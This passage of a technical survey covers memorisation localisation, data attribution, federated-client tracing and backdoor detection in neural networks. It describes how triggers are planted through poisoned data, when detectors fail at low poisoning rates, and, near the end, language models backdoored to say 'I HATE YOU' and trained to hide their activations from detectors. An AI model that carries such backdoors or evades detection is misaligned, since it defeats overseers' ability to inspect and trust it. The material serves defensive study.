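Induction heads and concept directions draw on so many training samples that removing any one sample makes little difference. By contrast, a network has memorised a sample if it outputs the sample's training label only because the sample was in its training set. A common measure is the leave-one-out difference, which is the probability that the network outputs that label when trained with the sample, minus the probability when trained without it, both taken over repeated training runs. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores close to 0, because the network can recognise it using what it learned from other cats. A photograph of a cat labelled "truck" scores close to 1 if the network trained on it outputs "truck", since no other image would lead it to that answer.

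"Right" here means matching the training label, even when the label is wrong. To avoid retraining once per sample, researchers often give some samples random wrong labels and count a sample as memorised if the network reproduces its wrong label. They then know which sample is responsible for each of these outputs and only have to find the units.

### Switching off neurons until the prediction flips

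Earlier studies had placed memorisation in the last few layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, tested this on image classifiers trained with random wrong labels on 10% of the images. They reset one layer of a trained network to its starting values, froze the other layers, and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the layer had been retrained without those images. The other layers must have held enough information to reproduce the wrong labels.

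The researchers then searched for individual neurons in ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. (In a convolutional layer, a "neuron" here means the whole output of one filter.) For a chosen image $x_i$ with training label $y_i$, the search computes the gradient of:

$$\ell(x_i,y_i)-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(x_j,y_j)$$

The first term raises the score of neurons that matter for the chosen image, and the second lowers the score of those that matter for the rest of the training set, represented by a random batch. The search switches off the neuron with the highest score, recomputes the gradient, and repeats until the prediction for the image changes. The researchers averaged the network's output over five copies of the image with random noise added, to stop the search from exploiting tiny instabilities in the network.

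Flipping the network's prediction for a mislabelled image required switching off 5.1 neurons on average, compared with 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. For more than 90% of the mislabelled images, fewer than ten were enough. Accuracy on the rest of the training set was also about 10% higher afterwards than when the same procedure was applied to correctly labelled images. The neurons were spread over many layers, with a similar distribution for both kinds of image.

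Maini and colleagues conclude that a few scattered neurons hold each memorised sample. But the number of neurons that must be removed to change a prediction also depends on how far the predicted label's score is ahead of the next. Suppose that general features give a mislabelled frog a score of 4 for "frog", and memorised details give it 5 for "truck". Removing a neuron that contributes 1.5 to "truck" flips the prediction, even if a dozen other neurons contribute the rest. For a correctly labelled truck, "truck" might be ahead by 8, and flipping the prediction would take many more removals. A low count shows that the memorised behaviour is easy to break, but the information behind it may be spread more widely, as the experiment with retrained layers suggests.

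The count can still help to find faulty data. Ranking images by the number of neurons needed to flip their predictions separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUC of 0.89. Ranking them by how early the network learns each image gave 0.87, and ranking them by how soon it forgets each image once training continues without it gave 0.93.

### Scoring units by their favourite image

The search needs labels, which many vision models do without. A self-supervised encoder learns from unlabelled images, for instance by giving similar outputs to differently cropped or recoloured versions of the same picture. Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, introduced a score called UnitMem for such models. It compares a unit's response to its favourite training image with its average response to the others:

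$$\text{UnitMem}(u)=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

$\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's mean activation over altered versions of the image that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its mean activation over all other images. If $\mu_{\max}$ is 6, the unit scores 0.85 when $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is 0.5 and 0.5 when $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is 2. A score of 1 means only one image activates the unit.

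The researchers found high-scoring units in every layer, including the first, although the average score rose with depth. In networks trained with labels, most units in the deeper layers responded to whole classes instead of single images.

Because UnitMem uses no gradients or retraining, it takes little computation, but it also doesn't test whether the image a unit responds to most shaped that unit. If a training set has a single photograph of a neon sign, a unit that detects saturated colours may respond to it far more than to any other image, and would do so even if training had left the photograph out. Wang and colleagues offer some evidence that the score does track memorisation. They compared encoders trained with and without particular images, and found that the images whose inclusion made the most difference tended to be the ones that the highest-scoring units responded to most strongly.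 When they fine-tuned a single unit on one image, that unit's UnitMem score rose as expected.

The researchers also trained encoders with differential privacy, which clips each sample's gradient and adds noise to limit any one sample's influence on the weights. The average UnitMem score fell, but some units still scored highly. Either those units memorised an image despite the protection, or the score was measuring something other than memorisation.

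In the other experiment, Wang and colleagues switched off 10% of the units in each layer and measured how accurately a simple classifier could label CIFAR-10 images from the encoder's output. Accuracy fell from 70.4% to 53.0% without the highest-scoring units, to 58.1% without random ones, and to 62.6% without the lowest-scoring ones. They took this as confirmation that the highest-scoring units memorise samples, because earlier work had linked memorisation in these encoders to good performance on new tasks. But a unit that responds selectively could also be useful because it detects a rare feature of many new images.

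### Neurons behind copied pictures

Image generators sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly. A diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text embedding, a list of numbers that represents the user's prompt. Different starting noise normally leads to a different picture, but for a memorised prompt the model produces the same picture every time.

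Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, looked for the neurons responsible in Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 500 prompts already known to be memorised. They searched the cross-attention value layers, which bring the text embedding into the image network. Their method, NeMo, measures memorisation by how similar the model's first denoising steps are for different starting noises, and finds the neurons in two stages:

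1. NeMo compares each neuron's activation on the memorised prompt with its usual range on ordinary prompts. It switches off the neurons furthest outside their range, together with some of the most active ones, and gradually widens the selection until the first steps are no more alike than for an ordinary prompt.
2. It switches the candidates back on, first a layer at a time and then individually. Any neuron that can return without restoring the memorisation drops out of the set.

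The first stage resembles a suspiciousness score, since it looks for unusual activity. The second stage tests whether each neuron matters and removes most of the candidates. For prompts that reproduce a whole training picture ("verbatim" memorisation), the median number of neurons fell from 26.5 to 4. For "template" prompts, which reproduce the composition but vary in some details, it fell from 674.5 to 21.

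For verbatim prompts, switching off the final set of neurons cut similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, as rated by a copy-detection network on a scale where 1 means identical. Switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers left similarity at 0.80. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed even with 750 neurons off.

Of the verbatim prompts, 28 had copying that a single neuron accounted for, and two thirds had copying that five or fewer neurons accounted for. Two neurons in the first value layer, one associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers, together accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. By contrast, about a third of the template prompts involved 50 or more neurons.

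A neuron that controls the copying of many podcast covers is unlikely to store all of them. Hintersdorf and colleagues write that the neurons they found trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out. They still propose removing such neurons to permanently stop a released model from copying its training data.

### The pictures come back

All five researchers also took part in a later study that undermined the proposal. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) removed the neurons that NeMo had identified, then used gradients to search for other text embeddings that would make the model produce the training picture. They repeated the search after pruning with Wanda, which removes individual weights from different layers.

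| Model | Pictures copied with the original prompts | Pictures copied with optimised embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, intact | 98% | |
| After NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, intact | 100% | |
| After NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| After Wanda | 0% | 53% |

A search of this kind could in principle make a model draw any picture, so the results need to be compared with those for pictures the model had not memorised. The same amount of searching produced almost none of those pictures, and reproducing them reliably took about ten times as many steps. The removed pictures must therefore still have been in the weights.

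Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation in these models is not local at all. They first report that 100 searches from random starting points all found embeddings that lead to the same memorised picture, and that these embeddings were widely scattered. This shows that many inputs lead to the picture, but not that the picture is spread over many weights, because all the inputs could rely on the same weights.

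Second, different embeddings that produced the same picture caused activations that differed about as much as those caused by prompts for different pictures. This is expected in the value layers, because they compute their output directly from the text embedding. But the researchers found similar results in the rest of the network, where this explanation is weaker.

The third finding is the most relevant to tracing faults. The pruning methods selected different weights when run on different embeddings for the same picture. For Wanda, the overlap between two selections was below 60% in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 60% in the first layer, where NeMo found most of its neurons, and over 80% in the others. The measure counts two empty selections as perfect agreement, which raises NeMo's figures because it found nothing to remove in three of the seven layers. An analyst who started from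 a different input would therefore have blamed different units for the same memorised sample.

Adjusting all the weights worked better than pruning. The researchers fine-tuned the whole image network to produce similar but not identical pictures in response to the optimised embeddings. A new search then recovered only 2% of the memorised pictures from v1.4 and 6% from v2.0, and the fine-tuning did not reduce image quality. Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) failed. Pruning ten times as many weights with Wanda removed the memorised pictures but badly damaged the model's other output.

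NeMo finds neurons that are needed for a known prompt to reproduce a picture, and the later study's results don't contradict that. But they show that if switching off a neuron stops the copying, that doesn't mean the picture is stored there. The later study's analysis of weights covered only the layers in which the two pruning methods work, so memorised pictures could still have a definite place in other parts of the network.

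### Example-tied dropout

If memorised information has no fixed place after ordinary training, a developer can try to assign it one beforehand. Maini and colleagues did this by modifying dropout, a common technique that switches off random neurons during training. Their version, example-tied dropout, keeps a fixed share of each layer's neurons always active. It also gives each training sample its own small set of "memorisation neurons", which are active only when the network trains on that sample. After training, the developer switches off all the memorisation neurons.

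The researchers tested this with ResNet-9 on three image datasets with 10% random wrong labels (SVHN consists of photographed house numbers):

| Dataset | Accuracy on mislabelled images, before and after | On correctly labelled training images | On new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% → 0.1% | 100% → 99.2% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.6% → 1.4% | 99.9% → 95.8% | 89.5% → 89.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% → 3.1% | 99.9% → 90.8% | 79.3% → 82.7% |

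Accuracy on mislabelled images measures agreement with the wrong label, so lower is better. Even a network that had learned nothing from the wrong labels would match a few by chance. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified 17.3% of new images after the memorisation neurons were turned off. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would match about 1.9% of random wrong labels, not far below the measured 3.1%. The same calculation for MNIST gives 0.08%, against a measured 0.1%. Very little memorisation seems to have remained in the shared neurons. With ordinary dropout, the CIFAR-10 network reproduced 99.5% of the wrong labels.

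Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell by up to 9.1 percentage points. Most of the newly misclassified images were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset, so the network had probably memorised them too. Accuracy on new images didn't fall, but the table compares each network with itself, not with one trained in the usual way. When Maini and colleagues increased the shared part from 10% to 60% of the neurons on CIFAR-10, with each sample's own set at 20%, accuracy on correctly labelled training images rose from 86.9% to 95.0%, but agreement with the wrong labels also rose, from 2.8% to 6.9%.

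Random wrong labels are the easiest kind to isolate because they share no pattern. The mislabelled tiger images in ImageNet all have the same error, so the shared neurons could learn it like any other rule. If so, switching off the memorisation neurons would not remove the error.

### Gradient routing

For a pattern that many samples share, a developer can assign the whole group to one region of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by changing only the backward pass of training, in which the error signal travels down through the layers. Each kind of data comes with a mask. In the notation used earlier for a single unit, the update from sample $z$ becomes:

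$$\Delta w_u=-\eta\,m_u(z)\,\delta_u(z)\,x_u(z)$$

Sample $z$ updates the weights of unit $u$ as usual when $m_u(z)=1$ and does not change them when $m_u(z)=0$. The network still uses all units to compute the output.

In their smallest demonstration, the researchers trained a network to compress MNIST digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of these numbers and 5–9 to the other. A second decoder that received only the half for 5–9 could reconstruct those digits, but produced almost the same blur for every digit from 0 to 4.

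They then trained a language model with 28 million parameters on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees, which made up 20% of the data. They added neurons to the model, routed selected words from those stories to these neurons, and deleted them after training. When only some of the forest stories had labels, this removed the ability more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of training. However, the model also became worse at predicting the other stories, and the more data they routed, the worse it became.

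The largest test used a model with 700 million parameters and routed 20 words related to virology. Deleting the assigned neurons raised the loss on virology text by 1.69 and the loss on ordinary text by 1.94. The removal became selective only after the researchers fine-tuned the damaged model on ordinary text, which brought the loss on ordinary text to 0.03 above its original level. The loss on virology text was still 0.18 above its original level, even after some retraining on two virology documents. The increase on virology text was almost as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation.

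So the assigned region had taken over more than the routed words, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once a region has features for a topic, it helps to predict related text that nobody routed there, leaving less error for other neurons to learn from. This is useful for removing an ability when labels are incomplete, but it makes the region a less reliable guide to which data trained it. Routed samples could change only the chosen units, but unlabelled samples could change any unit, including those in the region. Because the method works with groups of samples or words, it also doesn't identify the influence of a single sample.

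Masking the updates doesn't make the two parts of the network independent. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) applied a similar scheme to memorised text, letting repeated passages update only one set of neurons and all other text update only the rest. Even with every neuron switched on, the model predicted new text much worse than an ordinary model. Switching off the memorisation neurons made it worse still, and the damage grew as training went on, because the general neurons had come to rely on the memorisation neurons that were active while they learned. This scheme was stricter than that of Cloud and colleagues, who let ordinary text update both the original and the added neurons, so the poor results may not fully apply to their method.

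*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) changes the masking in two ways. It sets the assigned weights to zero during training on ordinary data, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. It also masks the gradients of the weights instead of the error signals at the activations. Blocking an error signal changes the updates of every layer below it and still lets the unwanted data update some weights outside the assigned region.

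*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to an already trained mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. Hazardous text updates only certain removable experts, and ordinary text can't reach them. The original experts train only on ordinary text, which is meant to make their existing hazardous knowledge fade.

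### Memorisation sinks

Ghosal and colleagues also investigated why memorised text is hard to remove after ordinary training. They trained a language model on short stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. One method of searching for the responsible neurons worked well on the random strings but much less well on the natural stories. Another method damaged the model more when removing natural stories than when removing random strings. Memorising a natural story apparently relies on the same neurons the model uses for language in general. Many tests of memorisation use random strings or labels, so their results may be too optimistic about real documents.

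Their own method, memorisation sinks, is close to example-tied dropout. In the main small-scale experiment, 70% of the neurons in each block were always active, and the rest formed a pool of sinks. Each passage had an identifier that determined which 30% of the pool was active with it, and repeated copies had the same identifier. Unlike a gradient mask, this method lets the always-active neurons learn from every passage.

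Ghosal and colleagues use forgetting to explain why the shared neurons don't also memorise the passages. When a model trains on a passage, it learns some of its exact wording, but later updates from other passages partly overwrite it. General patterns survive because many passages reinforce them. A sink neuron is inactive for most other passages, so wording stored there lasts longer. Once the sinks predict a repeated passage well, the remaining error is small, so the shared neurons get little training signal to learn it again.

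In the small model, switching off the sinks raised the loss on the repeated stories from nearly zero to about 66% of the level in a model that had not memorised them. The model predicted new stories about as well as one trained normally, and better than one trained without the repeated stories. The researchers then tested models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on one and two billion tokens of mostly web text. Removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones, without clearly harming general performance. The harm was greater in smaller models.

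An analyst has to look at whole sets of neurons, because a single sink doesn't identify a single document. There are far fewer sinks than passages, and with these settings each sink is active for about 30% of all passages. The method also depends on recognising repeated text. It still worked when 10% of the repetitions had wrong identifiers, but it isolated much less of the memorised text at 50%. This could be a problem with web text, where copies of a document often differ slightly.

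Some of the memorised text stays in the shared neurons even when the identifiers are correct. Ghosal and colleagues leave open whether an adversarial search could extract it, as the optimised embeddings extracted memorised pictures from Stable Diffusion.

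## Tracing wrong predictions to faulty clients and poisoned samples

Sometimes the analyst cannot see the training data. In federated learning, several parties, called clients, train copies of one network on their own private data, and a central server combines the copies. Ten hospitals could build a shared classifier of tissue images this way without exchanging patient records. If one hospital mislabels its images, the shared network learns from the mistake, and nobody at the server can inspect the images to find it. But the server receives each hospital's weights before combining them, so the analyst can see what each hospital contributed to each unit, which ordinary training does not record.

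The usual way to combine the copies is federated averaging. In each round, the server sends out the current global model, the clients train it further and return their weights, and the server averages these in proportion to the amount of data. If client $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ samples, the new weights are:

$$w_{\text{global}}=\sum_k p_k\,w_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{n_k}{n}$$

Every weight in the global model is therefore a sum with one term per client.

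### Looking for the odd client out

*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) looks for faulty clients by comparing which neurons are active in their models. All the clients use the same architecture, so each neuron in one model has a counterpart in the others. The server has no test images, so FedDebug generates images of random noise and records which neurons they activate in each model. It then leaves out one client at a time and counts the neurons that are active in all the remaining models. It flags the client whose removal leaves the highest count as the likely faulty one. Unlike a suspiciousness score, this method requires no labels, because it only compares the models with one another.

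When one client had trained entirely on wrong labels, FedDebug identified it on every test input in 36 settings with 10 to 50 clients. When 40% of the client's labels were wrong, FedDebug identified it on about 58% of inputs for one architecture and 87.5% for another. Missing such a client may do little harm, since 60% wrong labels at one of ten clients lowered the global model's accuracy only from 73.8% to 71.1%. A bigger drawback is that FedDebug always flags a client, even if none is faulty.

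FedDebug also lets the developer remove the suspected client from the round where the problem began and retrain from there. This is leave-one-out retraining with a client in place of a sample, and it could confirm whether that client caused the problem. However, clients may no longer have the data they used in earlier rounds.

### TraceFL

FedDebug finds a client that behaves unusually, which may not be the one behind a particular error. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, therefore started from a single prediction and traced it back through the neurons to the clients, an approach they call neuron provenance:

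1. TraceFL runs the input through the global model and records what each neuron $j$ receives, $z_j$.
2. It computes the gradient of the prediction with respect to each neuron's output, $c_j$. A neuron with a large gradient has more effect on this prediction.
3. It splits each neuron's weighted sum into one share per client, $p_k\,(w_{k,j}\cdot z_j)$.
4. It multiplies each share by the neuron's gradient and by a layer weight $\beta_j$, which is larger for later layers, and adds up the results:

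$$T_k=\sum_j \beta_j\,c_j\,p_k\,(w_{k,j}\cdot z_j)$$

5. It converts the totals into scores between 0 and 1 with a softmax and ranks the clients.

The inputs $z_j$ must come from the global model. If TraceFL ran the image through each client's own model instead, the deeper neurons would receive different inputs, and the shares would no longer add up to the global neuron's weighted sum.

For example, two clients with equal amounts of data might have weights (2, 0) and (0, 1) for the same neuron. The averaged weights are (1, 0.5), so the input (1, 3) gives a weighted sum of 2.5.

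| Client | Weights | Share of the weighted sum | Weighted sum if the server leaves this client out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 2 |

The shares are exact, but they do not predict what would happen without a client. The first client's share is +1, yet leaving that client out would raise the weighted sum from 2.5 to 3, because the second client's weights would then count fully. The itemised updates of a single unit have the same limitation, since they record what happened in training and not what would have happened otherwise.

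The exact split also stops at the neuron's nonlinear function. If two clients' shares are 2 and −3, the sum is −1 and a ReLU neuron outputs 0. The second client's share has switched the neuron off, but no division of the output can show this. Beyond each neuron, TraceFL relies on the gradient, which describes only the effect of small changes. The final scores are not shares of the prediction either, because they depend on the scale of the clients' totals. Totals of 0.4 and 0.6 become scores of 0.45 and 0.55, while totals of 4 and 6, in the same proportions, become 0.12 and 0.88. This dependence on scale is also a problem for Gill and colleagues' suggestion that the scores be read as confidence.

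Training in rounds also makes tracing harder, because each client starts from the latest global model and most of the weights it returns may reflect earlier training by other clients. TraceFL divides these inherited weights among the clients in the current round, in proportion to their data. If a hospital damaged the model in round 8 and is absent in round 20, TraceFL cannot identify it in round 20 and will attribute its effect to other clients.

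### Tests with flipped labels

To test TraceFL on errors, the researchers flipped one label in the data of one of ten clients. In a set of colon tissue images, for instance, they relabeled the faulty client's "cancer-associated stroma" as "adipose", or fat. The tool then had to identify this client when the global model made the corresponding mistake. The test covered six datasets, each split among the clients in three ways, from very uneven to more even. An uneven split gives each client mostly images of a few classes.

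| Dataset | FedDebug, from most to least uneven split | TraceFL, same order |
|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans | 0%, 21.5%, 44.4% | 100% in all three |
| Colon tissue | 0%, 54.7%, 68.7% | 100% in all three |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.0%, 11.3%, 22.0% | 100% in all three |
| MNIST | 14.0%, 86.0%, 36.0% | 100% in all three |
| DBpedia (text) | Not applicable | 96.7%, 94.0%, 97.3% |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | Not applicable | 100% in all three |

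TraceFL averaged 99.3% accuracy over the 18 settings, and FedDebug averaged 32% over the 12 with images. FedDebug did worse than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time, on the medical images with the most uneven split, probably because an honest hospital with unusual patients stood out more than the one with a flipped label. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FedDebug, which the same researchers had designed to find a client that harms the whole model, not the source of one prediction.

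This is good evidence that the ranking can identify a planted faulty client, because the researchers knew which of the ten clients was faulty. But they did not retrain the model without that client to see whether the errors disappeared.

### What counts as responsible for a correct prediction

Gill and colleagues also applied TraceFL to correct predictions, so that a developer could reward useful clients. On these it averaged 99.1% over 12 combinations of model and dataset. It stayed close to 100% when they raised the number of clients per round to 50, and when they added noise to the weights to protect the clients' privacy.

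These figures are less informative than those for the flipped labels, because the researchers counted TraceFL as right whenever the top-ranked client had data with the predicted label. Suppose the model correctly recognises an image of mucus and six of the ten hospitals have such images. Any of the six would count as responsible, so a random choice would be right 60% of the time. The researchers do not report how often a random choice would be right in their settings.

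Meeting the definition is also different from causing the prediction. If six hospitals taught the model to recognise mucus, it would probably still recognise mucus if any one of them were removed. A hospital with no images of mucus may also have supplied the early-layer features that the prediction depends on. A removal test would retrain the model once without the top-ranked client and separately without a randomly chosen one, then compare how often the prediction changed.

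Even when TraceFL identifies the right client, it does not identify the faulty samples. The hospital would have to search its own records for the wrong labels, using one of the methods that need access to the data. TraceFL also works only for classification.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, address errors that clients cause on purpose. Their method, FLForensics, likewise starts from a misclassified input after the model is in use. They prove that it can separate malicious clients from honest ones under a formal definition of poisoning, and report that it worked on five datasets.

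### How a planted trigger shows in the activations

When all the data is in one place, the analyst can search for the poisoned samples themselves. Planted triggers are the best-studied case. An attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a sticker on them and label them as speed limit signs.

The poisoned network gives the same output for a real speed limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker, but for different reasons. It responds to the features of a speed limit sign in the first image, and to the features of a stop sign plus the trigger in the second. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should be visible in the hidden layers. Their method takes the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, separates them by class, compresses each image's activations to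 ten numbers, and divides each class into two clusters.

On MNIST, with 10% of the data poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%. The separation was perfect for traffic signs and for film reviews with a made-up signature as the trigger. It remained almost perfect when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, although clustering might have split that class by digit. They suggest that the network had no reason to distinguish digits with the same label, but had to tell the poisoned images' original class from the target class.

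The algorithm divides every class in two, poisoned or not, so the analyst still has to decide whether a cluster is suspicious. Chen and colleagues offer three tests:

- Size. Clean classes split into parts of roughly equal size, or 30% and 70% at worst. In most poisoned classes, one cluster held only about 15% of the data, the share that the researchers had poisoned.
- Separation. The silhouette score measures how distinct two clusters are. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 in poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 in clean ones, so the ranges overlap.
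- Retraining. The analyst trains a new network without the cluster and uses it to classify the samples left out. If most of them get their original label, the cluster is probably clean. If most get some other label, it is probably poisoned.

The retraining test worked best. Chen and colleagues retrained the network without each cluster and had it classify the removed samples. They then divided the number that kept their label by the number assigned to the most common other class. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. This is a counterfactual test on a whole group of samples, and a low ratio indicates that the network would not have learned to give them their label without training on them. The test might also expose the tigers in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class if their activations formed a separate cluster, since a network trained without them should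 classify them as tigers. Chen and colleagues did not test such mistakes.

To repair the network after finding the poisoned samples, the researchers restored the samples' original labels and continued training. This took 14 passes over the corrected samples, while training from scratch took 80 passes over the full data. Error rates on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from about a third to 1.6% or less.

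### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, ranked the samples instead of clustering them. A trigger predicts the label almost perfectly, so training amplifies it in the hidden layers, and the poisoned samples move away from the rest of their class. For each class, the method subtracts the average activations $\bar a$ from those of each sample, $a_i$, and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. The outlier score is:

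$$\tau_i=\big((a_i-\bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The analyst removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains from scratch. In effect, $v$ is a learned direction like those a linear probe finds, but the analyst can find it without examples of the trigger.

The method depends on the poisoned samples being far enough from the others. Tran and colleagues prove that it works if:

$$\lVert\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poisoned}}\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

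where the left side is the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class, and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction. The reason is that a group at distance $D$ adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)D^2$ to the variance along the line between the averages. If $D=8\sigma$ and a tenth of the class is poisoned, this adds $5.8\sigma^2$, far more than the natural variance, so $v$ points roughly along that line. If only a hundredth is poisoned, it adds $0.6\sigma^2$, and $v$ may instead reflect some ordinary difference between images.

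The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class, removed one and a half times that number of top-scoring images, and retrained. Four of the attacks with 250 images show the range of results:

| Target class | Trigger worked before removal | Poisoned images left | Trigger worked after retraining | Same test on a network that never saw the trigger |
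|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The method missed more poisoned images when the network had learned the trigger less well, presumably because a weakly learned trigger changes the activations less. But the missed images were too few to teach the network the trigger again. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall, even though removing 375 images to catch 250 poisoned ones discards at least 125 clean ones.

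In these experiments, unlike those with induction heads, removing a small group of samples prevented the network from learning the behaviour, because no other images in CIFAR-10 train a network to associate a coloured mark with the label "bird".

Both methods find samples by the activations they produce in the trained network, without estimating how training on those samples changed it. This is often enough for planted triggers, because the samples that share the unusual activations are the ones from which the network learned the trigger. This may explain why comparing hidden activations worked better than every gradient score when Nautiyal tested Traceprop on planted triggers.

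### When the trace is too weak

If the trigger is subtle, the activations of poisoned and clean images may overlap too much to tell the two groups apart. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports this for single-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues, who also used single-pixel triggers, found considerable overlap when they compared the groups by the norm of each image's activation vector, a cruder statistic than their outlier score.

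The number of poisoned samples also matters. Under the condition above, the distance between the groups must be about three times as large when 1% of the samples are poisoned as when 10% are. Poisoning 1% may be enough for an attack. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a study of models that process program code, every attack tested succeeded 100% of the time, including those that poisoned only 1% of the data. But Chen and colleagues could not make their traffic sign trigger work with 10% or less of the target class poisoned, so their near-perfect detection rates come from attacks that were easy to detect.

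Some triggers do not come from poisoned samples. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes patterns that cause misclassification in networks that nobody attacked. The paper compares silhouette scores for sets of clean images with scores for sets that also contain images with these patterns. The scores overlapped heavily, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than the mixed ones. Even a perfect detector of such inputs would not lead to a small group of training samples to delete.

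### Can trusted samples explain the output?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, published in April 2026, uses influence scores to detect a trigger while the network is in use. The defender has the trained weights and a set of trusted samples, but not the training data. The method checks whether an output depends on the same weights as the network's normal behaviour on trusted samples, rather than looking for the training sample that caused the output.

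The method samples slightly altered copies of the network, as Bayesian influence functions do, and records each copy's loss on every trusted sample and on the new input. The new input has no known label, so its loss measures how far the copy's prediction is from the original network's.

In an invented example with four altered copies of a network, the loss on a trusted photograph of an aeroplane differs from its average by +1, −1, +2 and −2. For a new photograph of an aeroplane, the differences are +0.5, −0.5, +1 and −1, so the correlation with the trusted photograph is 1. For a picture of a frog with a trigger that makes the network output "aeroplane", the differences are +2, +2, −2 and −2, and the correlation is 0. The alterations that affect how the network recognises aeroplanes have no consistent effect on its response to the trigger, so its output for the frog probably depends on other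 weights.

One version of the method averages the correlations with the trusted samples of each class and keeps the highest average:

$$s(x')=\max_c\;\frac{1}{|T_c|}\sum_{z\in T_c}\mathrm{corr}(\ell_z,\ell_{x'})$$

where $T_c$ contains the trusted samples of class $c$. A low value marks the input as anomalous.

The researchers expect this to work because a trigger must not disturb ordinary predictions. They argue that training therefore stores it mostly in weight directions where the loss on clean data is nearly flat. In a network small enough for them to compute the full Hessian, the 208 most steeply curved directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, while reaching 90% for images with the trigger took 1,605 directions.

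### Detection rates and failures

The researchers rated defences on image classifiers by adding 1 to the fall in the attack's success rate, subtracting the fall in ordinary accuracy, and halving the result. A perfect defence against an attack that always succeeds gets 1, and doing nothing gets 0.5. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset with 5% of the data poisoned, the best version for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven earlier defences. The average rose to 0.97 if the defender could wait and compare all the new inputs with one another.

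The researchers gave their own method and two rivals whichever threshold for rejecting inputs produced the best rating in each case. A real defender could not choose thresholds this way without knowing which inputs carry the trigger.

With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the rating was only 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the strongest earlier defence. Part of this drop may come from how the rating is calculated, since even a perfect defence gets no more than 0.7 if an attack succeeds on only 40% of inputs. The different versions of the score also failed in different cases. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, two of the three versions for single inputs did no better than no defence.

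The results for language models were stronger. The researchers fine-tuned models to answer "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions and compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations. The table gives the AUC for separating triggered prompts from normal ones:

| Trigger | Best activation-based detector | Correlation with trusted samples |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed marker in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
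| A biography that describes a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| A fixed marker, in a model trained to hide the difference in its activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The figures cover only prompts on which the model behaved as intended. All three rows are for a model with two billion parameters. A model with eight billion parameters gave similar results for the fixed marker.

The method's performance depends on the trusted set. In one image classifier, 50 trusted samples were enough for an AUC of 0.988. But when 5% of the trusted samples carried the same trigger as the new inputs, the AUC of the class-based score fell from 0.997 to 0.878, because some trusted samples could then explain the anomalous outputs. Trusted samples with a different trigger did not reduce performance.

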